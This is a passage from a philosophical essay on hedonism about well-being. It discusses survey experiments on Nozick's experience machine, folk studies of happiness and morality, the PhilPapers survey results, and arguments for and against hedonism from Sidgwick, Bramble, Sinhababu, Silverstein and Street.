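Hindriks and Douven offered people less strange alternatives to the machine. The first was an "experience pill", which works much like the machine but lets people stay in the world, and 53 per cent accepted it, compared with 29 per cent for the machine. When offered a pill that improves a person's abilities without changing her perception of reality, 89 per cent accepted.

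The rise from 29 to 53 per cent may reflect a dislike of tanks and electrodes, but the pill also changes what people have to give up. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who takes it still sees the world as it is and acts in it. She loses only the fit between her feelings and her situation. She might be cheerful at her brother's funeral, but the funeral would be real and she would know that he had died. A person who refuses the machine in order to stay in contact with reality can therefore consistently accept the pill. Hindriks told Mousa that the results fit "quite well with Nozick's intuitions". The popularity of the third offer also suggests that most people don't object to artificial improvements as such.

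In 2021, K. Inglis tested a version of the experience machine without the imitation world. In her scenario, every sentient being is connected to a "universal pure pleasure machine", which gives a constant high like that of heroin, with no imaginary novels or friends. When she asked people at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve, only 5.3 per cent said yes.

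This question is closer to hedonic utilitarianism than Nozick's is, because it is about the best future for everyone. If the machines would produce more pleasure than any other future, a hedonic utilitarian has to be among the 5.3 per cent. Inglis also extended the research beyond the English-speaking universities where De Brigard and Weijers recruited their students. But we can learn little about cultural differences from her figure, because she changed both the question and the country.

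Inglis takes her result to refute hedonism about well-being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious. Describing a future for all sentient beings may prompt a moral judgement rather than a judgement about each being's well-being. People may also have imagined that a life with nothing in it would be boring, although the story rules out boredom, or been disgusted by the comparison with heroin.

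### Students, philosophers and surveys

Smith also objected that De Brigard had surveyed only students, who are not typical of people in general. Weijers's surveys in 2011 and 2012 also used only students. Weijers replies that Smith's own participants, who came from two countries and many walks of life, gave fairly similar answers to De Brigard's students. The gap was 12 points, some of which may be due to Smith's emphasis on starting again. Weijers also found no statistically significant difference between the answers of philosophy and marketing students.

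Smith's other objection is that no survey can test the experience machine, because a student ticking a box in a lecture hall does not feel what she would feel if the machine were in front of her and the choice were final. This is a good reason not to treat the percentages as forecasts of what people would do. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a calm answer may be a better guide to what is good for someone than a frightened one. The objection would also count against Nozick's judgment that he would refuse, since he too only imagined the choice.

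Defenders of the original argument can say that students are the wrong people to ask. Philosophers have practice in sticking to the terms of an imagined case, so their judgements should be more reliable. Guido Löhr tested this in 2018 by giving several versions of the experience machine to philosophers and laypeople. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople ignored or added to the terms of the story when giving their reasons. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son," which may be a fine reason to stay out but does not bear on whether the machine would be good for her.

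Philosophers may also be biased. Textbooks have long taught that one should not plug in, and someone who has taught the case for twenty years may be repeating the accepted answer. Löhr's results don't show that training is useless, since the philosophers were slightly more consistent, but they do mean that expert agreement cannot make up for the weakness of the original case. People refuse Nozick's offer for too many reasons unrelated to well-being for their refusals to count as strong evidence against hedonism.

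### Equal pleasure

Cosker-Rowland avoided some of these difficulties by changing the story of Boris so that neither life is more pleasant. Half of his most enjoyable experiences have come from the machine and half from reality. The two lives he can choose between are equally long and happy, and both are very different from the reader's. The machine cannot fail, and Boris will not remember his choice. As before, the question was what would be best for Boris himself.

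Of 81 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, 73 (90 per cent) said that Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave written explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Status quo bias can hardly explain such a large majority, because Boris has spent as much time in one place as in the other. A preference for greater pleasure can't explain it either, unless people ignored what they had read.

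Participants had no box to tick for saying that the two lives would be equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this as a mistake that severely undermines the study. Cosker-Rowland answers that only one of the 73 people wrote that the choice made no difference, while most explained that reality matters in itself. People with no preference should also have ticked the two boxes about equally often. If 40 of the 81 had been indifferent and ticked at random, about 20 of them would have chosen the machine, but only eight people did.

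The last part of this answer is weaker than it looks, because indifferent people might not tick at random. Weijers and Nicholls argued that a hedonist with the slightest doubt should choose reality when doing so means no loss of pleasure. The written explanations are better evidence, since people who chose reality only as a precaution would have had no reason to write that it matters in itself. But people who had to pick one of two lives may have looked for a principle to justify their choice, and might have called the lives equal if the survey had let them.

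This experiment is the hardest of these for a hedonist to explain by a fondness for the familiar. But because Boris lost no happiness by choosing the real life, the 73 could include people who would give up years of happiness to avoid the machine and people who would enter it for one extra pleasant afternoon.

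## What the public and philosophers say well-being is

Researchers have to compare happiness with other good things to find out how much weight people give it, and ordinary lives suit this better than brains in tanks. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues (2024) wrote short life stories in which happiness, success and satisfied wishes do not always go together. They found no earlier experiment that tested all three of Parfit's kinds of theory against one another.

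### Happiness, success and getting what one wants

In their first study, 1,253 people on Mechanical Turk each read one story about a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a footballer. The stories varied how happy he was, how successful he was, or whether he had wanted that career, and kept the other two fixed. They then rated how well Richard's life went for him, from 1 (not well at all) to 7 (very well). The table gives the average ratings.

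| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Success | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Having the career he wanted | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

Success added 1.3 points to the readers' ratings and the wanted career added about 1, although neither changed Richard's happiness. Hedonists would have given the same ratings with or without them. Happiness added 2.8 points. Bronsteen and colleagues call the first result "well-being pluralism", meaning that people think several things make a life go well, and the second "hedonic dominance", meaning that people think happiness matters most.

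Nearly all of happiness's greater effect comes from the lower half of the scale. Going from sad to neutral raised Richard's rating by 1.9 points, while going from failure to middling success raised it by 0.5. Above neutral, the three gains were 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0. These readers thought misery was very bad for Richard, but that once he was no longer sad, having the career he wanted benefited him as much as becoming very happy. Bronsteen and colleagues suggest that happiness may matter less as people get happier, though they did not design the studies to test this. Ratings near 7 also have little room to rise, which could hide a difference at the top.

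The stories also differ in unintended ways. The sad painter feels he has never lived up to his promise, so readers may have rated him lower for disappointed ambition as well as sadness. The unsuccessful painter has to support himself by other means, so some readers may have pictured him as tired or short of money, even though the story describes his life as very happy.

The second study, with 1,128 people, tested cases where happiness conflicted with one of the other two. In one story, Jenny teaches ballet in a small town and is cheerful all day, but she has always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In the opposite story, she is that ballerina and would choose the same life again, but she feels bad most of the time. Other participants read about a doctor or a restaurant owner in a similar position. Happy people who lacked what they wanted received an average rating of 5.57, and unhappy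 people who had it received 3.71. When the stories varied success instead of satisfied wishes, the averages were 5.02 for happy people who had failed and 3.89 for unhappy people who had succeeded.

This comparison is fair only if Jenny is as happy in one story as she is satisfied in the other, which nobody can guarantee. Bronsteen and colleagues therefore rely more on a statistical model. They had asked readers how happy and successful each person was and whether she got what she wanted, and used the answers to predict the well-being ratings. In the stories about wishes, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived happiness went with a rise of 0.66 in well-being, compared with 0.18 for success and 0.09 for getting what one wanted. In the stories about success, the figures were 0.57, 0.20 and 0.41, so the gap between happiness and getting what one wanted was much smaller.

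Bronsteen and colleagues add that some readers may have taken "how well is Jenny's life going for her?" as a question about her mood, and that opinion might shift if the stories were explicitly about informed desires. A bigger limitation is that "success" here means success at work, and few philosophers would put fame at the top of an objective list. The ballet teacher has friends, while the ballerina has celebrity acquaintances she must keep impressing, so an objective list theorist could easily think the teacher better off. The study shows that people value happiness above career success and fame, but it doesn't test whether they value it above the goods that Polly lacks in her machine.

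### People who do not know the truth

Cases of deception are a closer test. Haybron started with informal surveys about a man who thinks his life is going well when it is in ruins. According to *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted*, a reply to one of his blog posts, people said that this man was happy but lacked well-being. Haybron concluded in *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness* that "happy" mainly refers to a state of mind, while "happy life" comes closer to meaning well-being.

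Later experiments had more mixed results. *Happiness and well-being* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) describes a man who is cheerful only because he does not know that his family and friends despise him. Readers rated him before and after learning of the deception. Bronsteen and colleagues, citing an earlier draft, report that the man's circumstances affected judgements of whether he was "doing well" or had a "good life" more than judgements of whether he was "happy". But for all three phrases, his state of mind affected the ratings more than the facts he did not know. Two further experiments combined good and bad circumstances with good and bad moods. Circumstances had a "sizeable" effect on the ratings, though a much smaller one than mood.

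The public therefore agrees with Kagan that his deceived businessman has lost something, but seems to think he has lost less than many philosophers think. This is awkward for strict hedonists and for critics who think the man's happiness is nearly worthless.

However, readers do not always accept what a story tells them. In *Not More than a Feeling*, Reuter, Messerli and Barlassina (2022) described John, a physicist who spends four years failing to solve a problem. In one version he feels good almost every day but is dissatisfied with his life, and in another he is satisfied but feels bad. People called the first John happy and the second unhappy, with averages of 5.14 and 3.23 out of 7 in the larger of two studies. But in the smaller study, about 32 per cent of those who read that John felt good but was dissatisfied said that he was satisfied, apparently inferring this from his mood. Readers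 of the other stories may have made similar inferences, for instance that a failed painter cannot be as happy as a famous one.

### Wrongdoers who feel fine

Researchers disagree about whether "happy" also carries a moral judgement. Jonathan Phillips and colleagues (2017) described people who feel good, rarely feel bad and are satisfied with their lives, and varied only whether they behave well or badly. In one story, a nurse who loves her work either gives sick children vitamins or secretly poisons them. Readers who saw both versions of a story rated the good person's happiness at 6.48 out of 7 and the bad person's at 5.63. Phillips and colleagues concluded that the ordinary idea of happiness is partly moral.

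Kneer and Haybron (2023), in *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, reanalysed the same data and found that 67 per cent of readers had given both people the same rating. The average differed because of the other third. About 80 per cent rated the murderous nurse as happy as the kind one, but only half did so for an uncle who abuses his niece, and about 60 per cent for a janitor who steals from students to buy alcohol. If wrongdoing itself lowered the ratings, we would not expect the nurse, who kills children, to have the highest share of equal ratings. Readers' comments suggest instead that they doubted the uncle and the janitor felt as good as the stories claimed. One called the uncle "a very sick person" who can't really be happy, and several took the janitor for an unhappy alcoholic.

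Kneer and Haybron then tested wrongs that a contented person could more easily live with. They compared a slave owner in the American South of the early 1800s, who sleeps well and pays little attention to his slaves' suffering, with an equally cheerful doctor. They also compared a medieval warrior who tortures captives with a merciful trader. About four in five of the 164 participants rated the wrongdoer exactly as happy as the other man. When asked directly, about four in five also chose to use "happy" to mean only a state of mind. However, the slave owner takes "great pleasure" in everyday activities, while the doctor takes pleasure in many of them, and this difference could have hidden a small tendency to rate wrongdoers as less happy.

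In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* (2024), Kneer and Haybron asked 283 people how happy good and bad men were, how well they were doing and how good a life they led. Roughly three quarters thought the bad man was just as happy as the good man and doing just as well, but most denied that he led as good a life. The average gap between good and bad men was 0.36 standard deviations for happiness, 0.43 for doing well and 1.02 for leading a good life.

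This gives some support to the hedonist's claim that a sadist can benefit from cruelty, and to de Lazari-Radek and Singer's suspicion that people mix up moral judgements with judgements of well-being. A philosopher who asks whether Crisp's composer had a better life than the kidnapped child may get an answer about everything worth having in a life, rather than about what was good for the person living it. The evidence is weaker for well-being than for happiness, because "doing well" can mean being prosperous, as the slave owner was.

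### What people would choose

The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues asked people about choices for their own lives, rather than asking them to rate a stranger's. For each pair of options, people said which they would choose and which would make them happier. In one pair, the first job paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the second paid $140,000 and allowed six. The two answers usually matched. When they didn't, people's expectations about purpose, control over their lives, social status and their families' happiness helped explain their choices.

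The mismatches count against psychological hedonism but are weaker evidence about well-being. A father who takes the better-paid job for his children's sake may think it will be worse for him, and a hedonist can agree. Someone who takes it for the status is a harder case, because she seems to want something other than happiness for herself. A preference theorist can say she gets what is best for her, whereas a hedonist has to say she chose what was worse for her, at least if she predicted her feelings correctly.

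### What philosophers accept

Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take part in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, and 1,785 completed it. About 970 answered an optional question on well-being. They could endorse more than one view, and the table counts everyone who accepted or leaned towards each view.

| View of well-being | Endorsed it | Endorsed only it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism or experientialism | 13% | 10% |
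| Desire satisfaction | 19% | 15% |
| Objective list | 53% | 50% |
| Other answers | 20% | |

Even the 13 per cent probably overstates support for hedonism, because experientialism covers any theory on which only experiences make a life go well. Someone who thinks the experience of insight matters beyond its pleasantness could also have chosen it. Support for hedonic utilitarianism must be lower still, because that view also requires consequentialism, which about 31 per cent of the philosophers endorsed. If experientialism and consequentialism were unrelated, only about 4 per cent would hold both. They may well go together, which would raise the figure, but it cannot exceed 13 per cent of those who answered.

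Asked separately whether they would enter the experience machine, 77 per cent of the philosophers said no and 13 per cent said yes. The 2009 survey included neither question, so these surveys can't show whether hedonism has become more popular since Feldman and Crisp revived it.

### How far apart the two groups are

Bronsteen and colleagues see a notable gap between the public, who give happiness the most weight, and philosophers, who rank hedonism last. They suggest that philosophers may feel the same pull towards happiness but overrule it on reflection, that philosophers' training may change how they react to cases, or that the people who become philosophers may have been unusual to begin with.

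They also mention a simpler possible explanation, which probably accounts for much of the gap. Some philosophers may have read "hedonism" in its standard sense, as the claim that pleasure is the only thing that makes a life go well. A philosopher who reacted to Richard exactly as the public did would have to reject that claim. If she thinks pleasure makes up 70 per cent of a good life, and friendship and achievement the rest, the closest option on the survey is the objective list, which can include pleasure. The 53 per cent may therefore include many people who care about happiness as much as Jenny's readers did.

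The two studies also asked different questions. Bronsteen and colleagues had people rate particular lives, while Bourget and Chalmers had philosophers choose a theory. The answers are closer when the questions are more alike. The philosophers' 77 per cent falls between the 71 and 84 per cent of ordinary participants who refused versions of Nozick's machine in earlier experiments. Philosophers' modest support for desire satisfaction may be a real difference, but the public also gave it little weight in Jenny's case. Learning more would require giving Richard's and Jenny's stories to philosophers, as Bronsteen and colleagues propose.

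### What a count can show

A vote on what is good for people could be evidence, though not proof, if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics in 1785. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. That falls to about 16 per cent if each person's chance is 45 per cent. With larger groups, both figures are further from 50 per cent.

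So a count helps only if we already have reason to trust the people counted, and on well-being we cannot check their past answers against the truth. Philosophers also do not judge independently, because they have read the same books and often learned from the same teachers. Their judgements about cases can be unstable too. Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers about two ways to save five people from a runaway trolley: diverting it towards one person, or pushing a man into its path. The share who would divert it varied by about 12 percentage points depending on the order of the questions. Order effects that strong seem to be unusual, but they are a reason not to treat expert opinion as a reliable measure of the truth.

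Surveys are more useful for checking what philosophers assume about everyone else, since many arguments begin with the claim that some judgement is common sense. Most ordinary people accept that a cheerful wrongdoer can be happy, so a critic of hedonism who says they find this impossible is mistaken. A hedonist who says that only philosophers worry about undetected deception is also mistaken.

Bronsteen and colleagues think such opinions also matter for a deeper reason. If Railton's test is sound, a theory that makes well-being depend on something nobody could care about faces a serious objection. Hedonism passes the test easily, because nearly everyone cares about how their life feels. But theories that add friendship, success or knowledge also pass, so the test gives hedonists no reason to leave those things out.

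## Arguments that only pleasure is good

Hedonism claims that pleasure is good in itself and that nothing else is. Few philosophers deny that innocent pleasure is good, but they disagree about whether anything else is good in itself. Most arguments for hedonism support the second claim much less than the first. Some of these arguments concern only what is good for a person, but a hedonic utilitarian also needs a conclusion about what is good in general, which other arguments address.

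### Sidgwick's argument from consciousness

In the third book of *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick looks for what is ultimately good, meaning good as an end and not just as a means. His argument has three premises:

1. Only conscious life can be ultimately good, and only when it is desirable.
2. Conscious life consists of feelings, thoughts and acts of will.
3. Thoughts and acts of will are neither desirable nor undesirable apart from the feelings that accompany them, their effects and their relation to things outside the mind.

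He concludes that the ultimate good is desirable feeling, or pleasure.

Sidgwick supports the first premise by pointing out that a living body, considered only as moving particles, seems neither good nor bad. Survival does not seem good in itself either. If all life were as undesirable as the worst parts of his own, he would judge anything that preserved it "unmitigatedly bad". Even a virtuous life seems to need tolerable experience to be good. Sidgwick doubts that any modern thinker would call a martyr's hours of torture desirable in themselves, though some Greek philosophers thought a virtuous life would still be good for a man in extreme pain. This example is too weak to support his premise, because virtue could add something good to the martyr's life even if the torture takes away far more.

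An example makes the premise about thoughts easier to accept. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem. If we ignore her satisfaction and whether the proof is correct, all that remains is a thought passing through her mind, and it is hard to see what is good about it. Sidgwick argues that people who value knowledge usually care about the relation between the mind and the facts. If a man gives up his comfort for a painful belief he thinks is true, and later learns that it is false, he will think he chose badly. If he had wanted only the state of mind, the discovery would not matter to him, because he got what he wanted.

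This is a good argument against anyone who thinks the experience of insight is valuable beyond its pleasantness. But it also describes well what Molly has and Polly lacks. Sidgwick saw that someone might count a relation to reality as good in itself, and he asked readers to judge the matter "in a cool hour". He thought they would find nothing good in it apart from the happiness it brings to someone. So the argument rests on an intuition that most philosophers today do not share.

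Moore found another gap in Sidgwick's argument. Suppose that enjoying a sunset is worth 10 points and seeing it without enjoyment is worth nothing. Sidgwick would infer that the enjoyment is worth 10. But enjoyment alone might be worth 2, with the other 8 coming from its combination with beauty. Moore complained that Sidgwick had considered the contemplation of beauty in isolation but had never done the same for pleasure. He asked readers to imagine someone conscious of pleasure and nothing else, not even of being conscious, and was sure that nobody would find this very desirable.

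A hedonist can answer that such a state is almost impossible to imagine, and that readers may be picturing boredom instead. This reply weakens Moore's verdict on bare pleasure but not his point about wholes and parts. Pleasure on its own could be very good without accounting for all the value of a pleasant experience.

Sidgwick also challenged anyone who thinks truth and beauty are good in themselves to give a common standard for weighing them against each other and against happiness. He had found none that deserved serious consideration. Objective list theorists still have trouble saying how much pleasure would make up for what Polly lacks. But a rate of exchange can exist even if nobody knows it, as hedonists must also say about pleasure and pain.

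### Whatever benefits us must affect our experience

Bramble finds most arguments for hedonism unconvincing but thinks one is very strong. It has three steps:

1. Something can benefit or harm a person only if it affects how her experiences feel.
2. This is probably because benefiting and harming people just consists in affecting their experiences.
3. If so, it probably consists in affecting their pleasures and pains.

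Bramble calls the first step the experience requirement. Someone might accept it and still think that a benefit requires both pleasure and something else, such as real fame. Bramble replies that, on this view, a woman who lost her fame without finding out would become worse off even though her experiences had not changed, which the requirement rules out.

Readers who think Polly is worse off than Molly already reject the requirement, so Bramble offers them an argument about the dead. If fame or a satisfied desire could benefit someone without affecting her experiences, it could do so after her death. But nothing can benefit the dead, so nothing can benefit anyone without affecting her experiences. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson became very famous after they died, as they had dearly wished. Bramble argues that if this had benefited them, their lives would turn out not to have been so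 unfortunate. Yet we still think of those lives as unfortunate, partly because the recognition came too late.

Bramble admits that posthumous fame might benefit people only slightly, but he can't think of a principled reason why the benefit would always be slight. A critic may not need such a reason, because even a large benefit can be outweighed. If loneliness and illness made van Gogh's life worse by 100 points and his later fame was worth 30, the fame did him considerable good and his life was still unfortunate.

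The argument also works less well for knowledge and friendship than for fame, because a person can be famous after death but can't know anything or spend time with friends. Someone can therefore believe that knowledge benefits the living in ways they do not feel but can't benefit the dead.

Another weak point is Bramble's assumption that if every benefit must show up in experience, only pleasure can be a benefit. Freud, who preferred thinking in torment to dulling his mind, might have agreed that every benefit must show up in experience and still have thought that clear thinking was good beyond any pleasure in it. Sidgwick's argument about bare thoughts would help Bramble here, and the experience requirement would help Sidgwick exclude relations to reality. Together, the two arguments would nearly establish hedonism, but only for readers who accept both.

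Bramble concludes that only a felt-quality theory of pleasure fits the requirement. On an attitudinal theory, a sensation could become a pleasure merely because the person started to want it, even if it felt the same as before. Feldman and Heathwood, who hold attitudinal theories, therefore cannot easily use this argument.

### Knowing pleasure by feeling it

Other hedonists begin with how we find out that anything is good. Sidgwick defined pleasure as a feeling that seems desirable, considered merely as a feeling, to the person who has it. Shaver (2016) explains in *Sidgwick on Pleasure* that the British philosophers T. H. Green and F. H. Bradley objected that this definition makes "pleasure is good" an empty truth. Shaver replies that a feeling can seem desirable without being so, which is what the Stoics thought about pleasure. But if something seems a certain way, that is usually some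 reason to believe it is, so the definition gives Sidgwick an argument that pleasure is good, though not that nothing else is.

The American philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette makes a bolder claim, that we observe the goodness of pleasure directly. She imagines a scientist listing every quality that human experience contains. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities are left, and the scientist can describe them only as "good" and "bad". Her argument is roughly this:

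1. Pleasant experiences have a felt quality of goodness.
2. For something to be good in itself just is for it to have that quality.
3. Only experiences can have it.

It follows that only pleasant experiences are good in themselves. Rawlette adds that if someone sincerely claimed that unpleasant feelings are good in themselves in every way, we would suspect that they meant something else by those words.

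A sceptic can agree that pleasure feels good and still ask whether this makes it good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of arguments that move from the first claim to the second have yet to explain how the second follows. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this kind of reasoning a bad argument. He considers the view that the value of pleasure is something in addition to the pleasure itself. If that view is right, someone could feel pleasure without being aware of its value.

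Rawlette's second premise rules out that possibility by definition, and is the only part of her argument that excludes other goods. But the definition is hard to believe, because it implies that people who call knowledge good in itself are misusing the word "good", like someone who calls a number loud. Yet hedonists seem to understand these people when they argue with them. Without the definition, observing that pleasure is good doesn't show whether knowledge is good too.

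Neil Sinhababu, a philosopher in Singapore, avoids this problem by arguing from the unreliability of other moral beliefs. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, reasons as follows:

1. People disagree so widely about morality that a great many moral beliefs must be false.
2. Where error is this common, we should keep only those beliefs that come from a reliable source.
3. Introspection is a reliable source of beliefs about experience, and it reveals that pleasure is good.
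4. No other source of moral beliefs is reliable on its own.

He concludes that we should believe in pleasure's goodness and whatever follows from it, and give up our other moral beliefs.

Sinhababu illustrates how deep the disagreement goes with the end of the *Odyssey*, where the hero's son hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. The poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Introspection, by contrast, does well on questions such as whether seeing a lemon is a bright experience, and Sinhababu thinks we can recognise the goodness of pleasure in the same way. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* compares this to trusting Galileo's telescope about Jupiter's moons, which people had good reason to do because it was right about distant things on earth.

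In the earlier paper, Sinhababu asks readers to doubt other goods but not to reject them, because introspection cannot show that pleasure is the only good. Galileo similarly had no reason to conclude that Jupiter had only the four moons he found, and astronomers have since found dozens more. Introspection is an even worse guide to other goods than his telescope was to other moons, because it cannot produce beliefs about anything outside experience. Even if real friendship had value apart from the feelings that go with it, introspection would not reveal that value.

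In the later essay he concludes that pleasure is "probably the only good thing", and suggests on grounds of simplicity that pleasure and goodness are the same, much as chemists decided that water is H₂O before they had tested all of it. But chemical tests could have shown that some water was made of something else, whereas introspection could never show that something outside experience was good.

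Another difficulty is that introspection may reveal more than one kind of goodness. Sinhababu thinks all pleasures share a thin quality of feeling good. He concedes that if Feldman is right that they do not, each basic kind of pleasant feeling has its own kind of goodness. A hedonic utilitarian would then need a way to convert between pleasures before adding them up.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a simpler argument from Crisp. Serious thinkers have rarely held that innocent pleasure is worthless or that pain is not bad, but they have constantly argued about goods such as deep personal relationships. Crisp says this puts those goods "on a significantly weaker footing" and concludes that we have more reason to believe hedonism.

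The encyclopedia raises two doubts about this record. Western philosophy comes from an unusually individualistic culture, where a good that a person can have alone may seem more obvious than one that requires someone else. Most of the thinkers were also men in societies that expected women to look after relationships.

Disagreement also counts against hedonism. Nearly everyone agrees that pleasure is good, but few philosophers accept that nothing else is. At most, Crisp's argument shows that we should be less confident that friendship is good than that pleasure is, not that we should give friendship no weight.

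### Whether pleasure explains other values

If we ask why music, health or money is good, the answer often mentions enjoyment or relief from suffering. If we ask why enjoyment is good, there seems to be nothing more to say. A hedonist can turn this into an argument:

1. The pleasure that other good things bring, or the pain they prevent, is the best explanation of why they are good.
2. Nothing further explains why pleasure is good.
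3. So pleasure is the only thing that is good in itself.

Sidgwick thought ordinary opinion supported the first premise, because people praise things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. They admire a science most when it has proved fruitful. When a line of research comes under serious attack, as experiments on live animals did in Sidgwick's time, both sides argue mainly about its benefits and harms. And if devotion to virtue became so fanatical that it made everyone less happy, most of us would say it had gone too far.

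Moore doubted that the proportion holds, but his main reply was that it would not matter if it did. Pleasure could always accompany other goods in the same proportion, which would make it an excellent sign of how good something was without making it the only good thing about it. He also thought Sidgwick's examples showed only that people don't call a thing good unless it brings more pleasure than pain. If we set aside later effects, common sense often ranks a less pleasant state above a more pleasant one, as Mill did with his higher pleasures.

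The argument also assumes that explanations of value stop only at pleasure. If someone asks a woman why it is good to have a friend who cares about her, she may say that she enjoys the friend's company. Or she may find the question odd, just as she would if asked why it is good to enjoy herself. The argument will attract people who already lean towards hedonism, but it gives objective list theorists little reason to change their minds.

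### Why we might value friendship anyway

None of these arguments explains why so many people judge that Molly's life went better than Polly's. Hedonists therefore offer a debunking argument, which is an argument that a belief deserves less trust because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. In its simplest form:

1. Truth, friendship and achievement usually bring pleasure, and they helped our ancestors survive.
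2. People tend to value for their own sake the things that have done this.
3. So we would value truth, friendship and achievement for their own sake even if only pleasure were good.

The conclusion is that our valuing them is little or no evidence against hedonism.

Silverstein takes his account of how desires form from Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. Suppose a student takes up philosophy because she enjoys it. The enjoyment strengthens her desire to study until she wants to do it for its own sake, and she would carry on for a while even if it stopped making her happy. Mill made a similar point about money, which at first is no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" but some people come to love for itself. In the same way, people repeatedly find that deception ends in misery, so they come to want contact with reality even when losing it would not make them less happy, as in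 the experience machine.

Silverstein's debunking argument can remove nearly all the force of the evidence against hedonism, but it does not turn that evidence into support for hedonism. Suppose a reader starts by giving equal chances to hedonism and to the view that friendship is good in itself. She thinks people would be 95 per cent likely to value friendship for its own sake if it were good in itself, but only 20 per cent likely if hedonism were true. On learning that they do value it for its own sake, she should be 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83 per cent, confident that hedonism is false. If Silverstein persuades her to raise the 20 per cent to 90, her confidence should fall to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent.

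Silverstein argues that if happiness is the source of all our desires, the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing good for us. But the origin of a desire does not determine what is worth wanting. A child may learn to read because it pleases her mother, but pleasing her mother is not the only good thing about reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggests that the reasoning might work equally well in reverse, since pleasure often leads to achievement and independence.

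The psychological account also doesn't explain why we value only some sources of pleasure for their own sake. A good mattress brings comfort every night for years, yet nobody thinks owning one is good in itself. If we came to desire for its own sake whatever brings us pleasure, we would value mattresses the way we value friends.

Hedonists can explain the difference with the paradox of hedonism, the idea that people who want only pleasure may get less of it. Dietz (2018), in *Explaining the Paradox of Hedonism*, discusses several explanations, including that people are bad at predicting what will please them. Sidgwick's explanation is more useful here. People have to care about their friends to get the pleasures of friendship, just as the tennis player has to care about winning to get the most enjoyment from the game. But a mattress is just as comfortable for someone who cares only about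 comfort. So we would expect people to value friends, knowledge and achievement for themselves, and mattresses only as a means, even if hedonism were true. That is roughly what we find, though Mill's lovers of money do not fit the pattern.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Hedonism*, some critics worry that the paradox makes hedonism self-defeating, because those who pursue its goal are less likely to reach it. But a theory of what is good need not require people to keep aiming at it, just as utilitarianism does not require the nurse to calculate all night. Dietz, in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, thinks there is a more defensible objection to hedonism about well-being. He adds that the same objection can be used against desire theories and hybrid theories, so it gives little reason to prefer either of those.

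The paradox also supports Silverstein's suspicion of the experience machine argument. Pursuing one's own happiness directly tends to fail in ordinary life, so our habits have not prepared us for a machine in which it would succeed. This is a plausible reason to distrust a strong reluctance to plug in, but a weaker reason to distrust someone who has considered the explanation carefully and still thinks that the astronomer whose theory was true had the better life.

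Such a person may be responding to a good reason as well as to a habit. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares this to mathematics. Competent people often believe a result after seeing why it is true, so an account of our mathematical beliefs that mentioned only scientific causes would be incomplete. If people sometimes see why friendship is good, an account of why they want it that mentions only past pleasures is incomplete in the same way. A hedonist will deny that they see this, but the history of their desires cannot show that the hedonist is right.

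Such histories also call for caution because, as Kahane notices in *Evolution and Impartiality*, writers' opinions about which moral views evolution can explain tend to fit suspiciously well with the views they already hold.

### Whether evolution also explains our view of pain

Our beliefs about pleasure and pain are open to the same suspicion. Animals that did not mind being burned would have left fewer descendants, so we would probably think pain is bad whether or not it was. If this kind of explanation undermines belief in the value of friendship, it seems to undermine the hedonist's belief that pleasure is good and pain is bad too.

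Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, raises the problem for all realists, who think that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone values. Natural selection has deeply influenced what we value. If that influence was unrelated to the truth about value, our judgements are probably badly mistaken. If selection instead favoured ancestors who could grasp such truths, realists need to explain this scientifically, and Street thinks the explanation they would have to give is a bad one. She also argues against realism about the badness of pain.

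Kahane (2011) argues in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that if such arguments work at all, they lead to a radical revision of our views about value, so people cannot use them to debunk only the beliefs they dislike. In *Evolution and impartiality*, he applies this point to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who use evolution to attack egoism. According to the abstract, either they must also give up the conviction that suffering is bad, or whatever saves that conviction will save their opponents' views too.

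Hedonists answer that we know pain is bad from being in pain, not merely because evolution has left us inclined to think so. Sinhababu argues that selection made introspection generally reliable, because creatures that could not tell what they were experiencing would have formed few useful beliefs about their surroundings. On this account, the belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of that ability. Other moral beliefs may have survived because they helped people get along, and we have no comparable reason to trust the processes behind them. Bramble also denies that it is easy to debunk the belief that pleasure is good for us and pain is bad for us. One reason to agree is that an animal already desperate to escape a fire would gain little from also thinking that its pain was bad.

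The answer works only if the badness of pain is part of how pain feels. Natural selection favors animals that are right about whether a burn hurts, but it doesn't favor being right about whether hurting is objectively bad, because an animal that fled the fire with no opinion on the matter would do just as well. Rawlette and Sinhababu think the feeling and its badness are the same thing, which would mean that knowing one is knowing the other. Street would reject this, and introspection alone does not show who is right. Katz (2008) thinks neuroscience could bear on the question. It might show that our talk of hedonic reasons is a recent adaptation, a story people share because it helps them cooperate, or it might confirm that we are responding to something deep in the biology of feeling.

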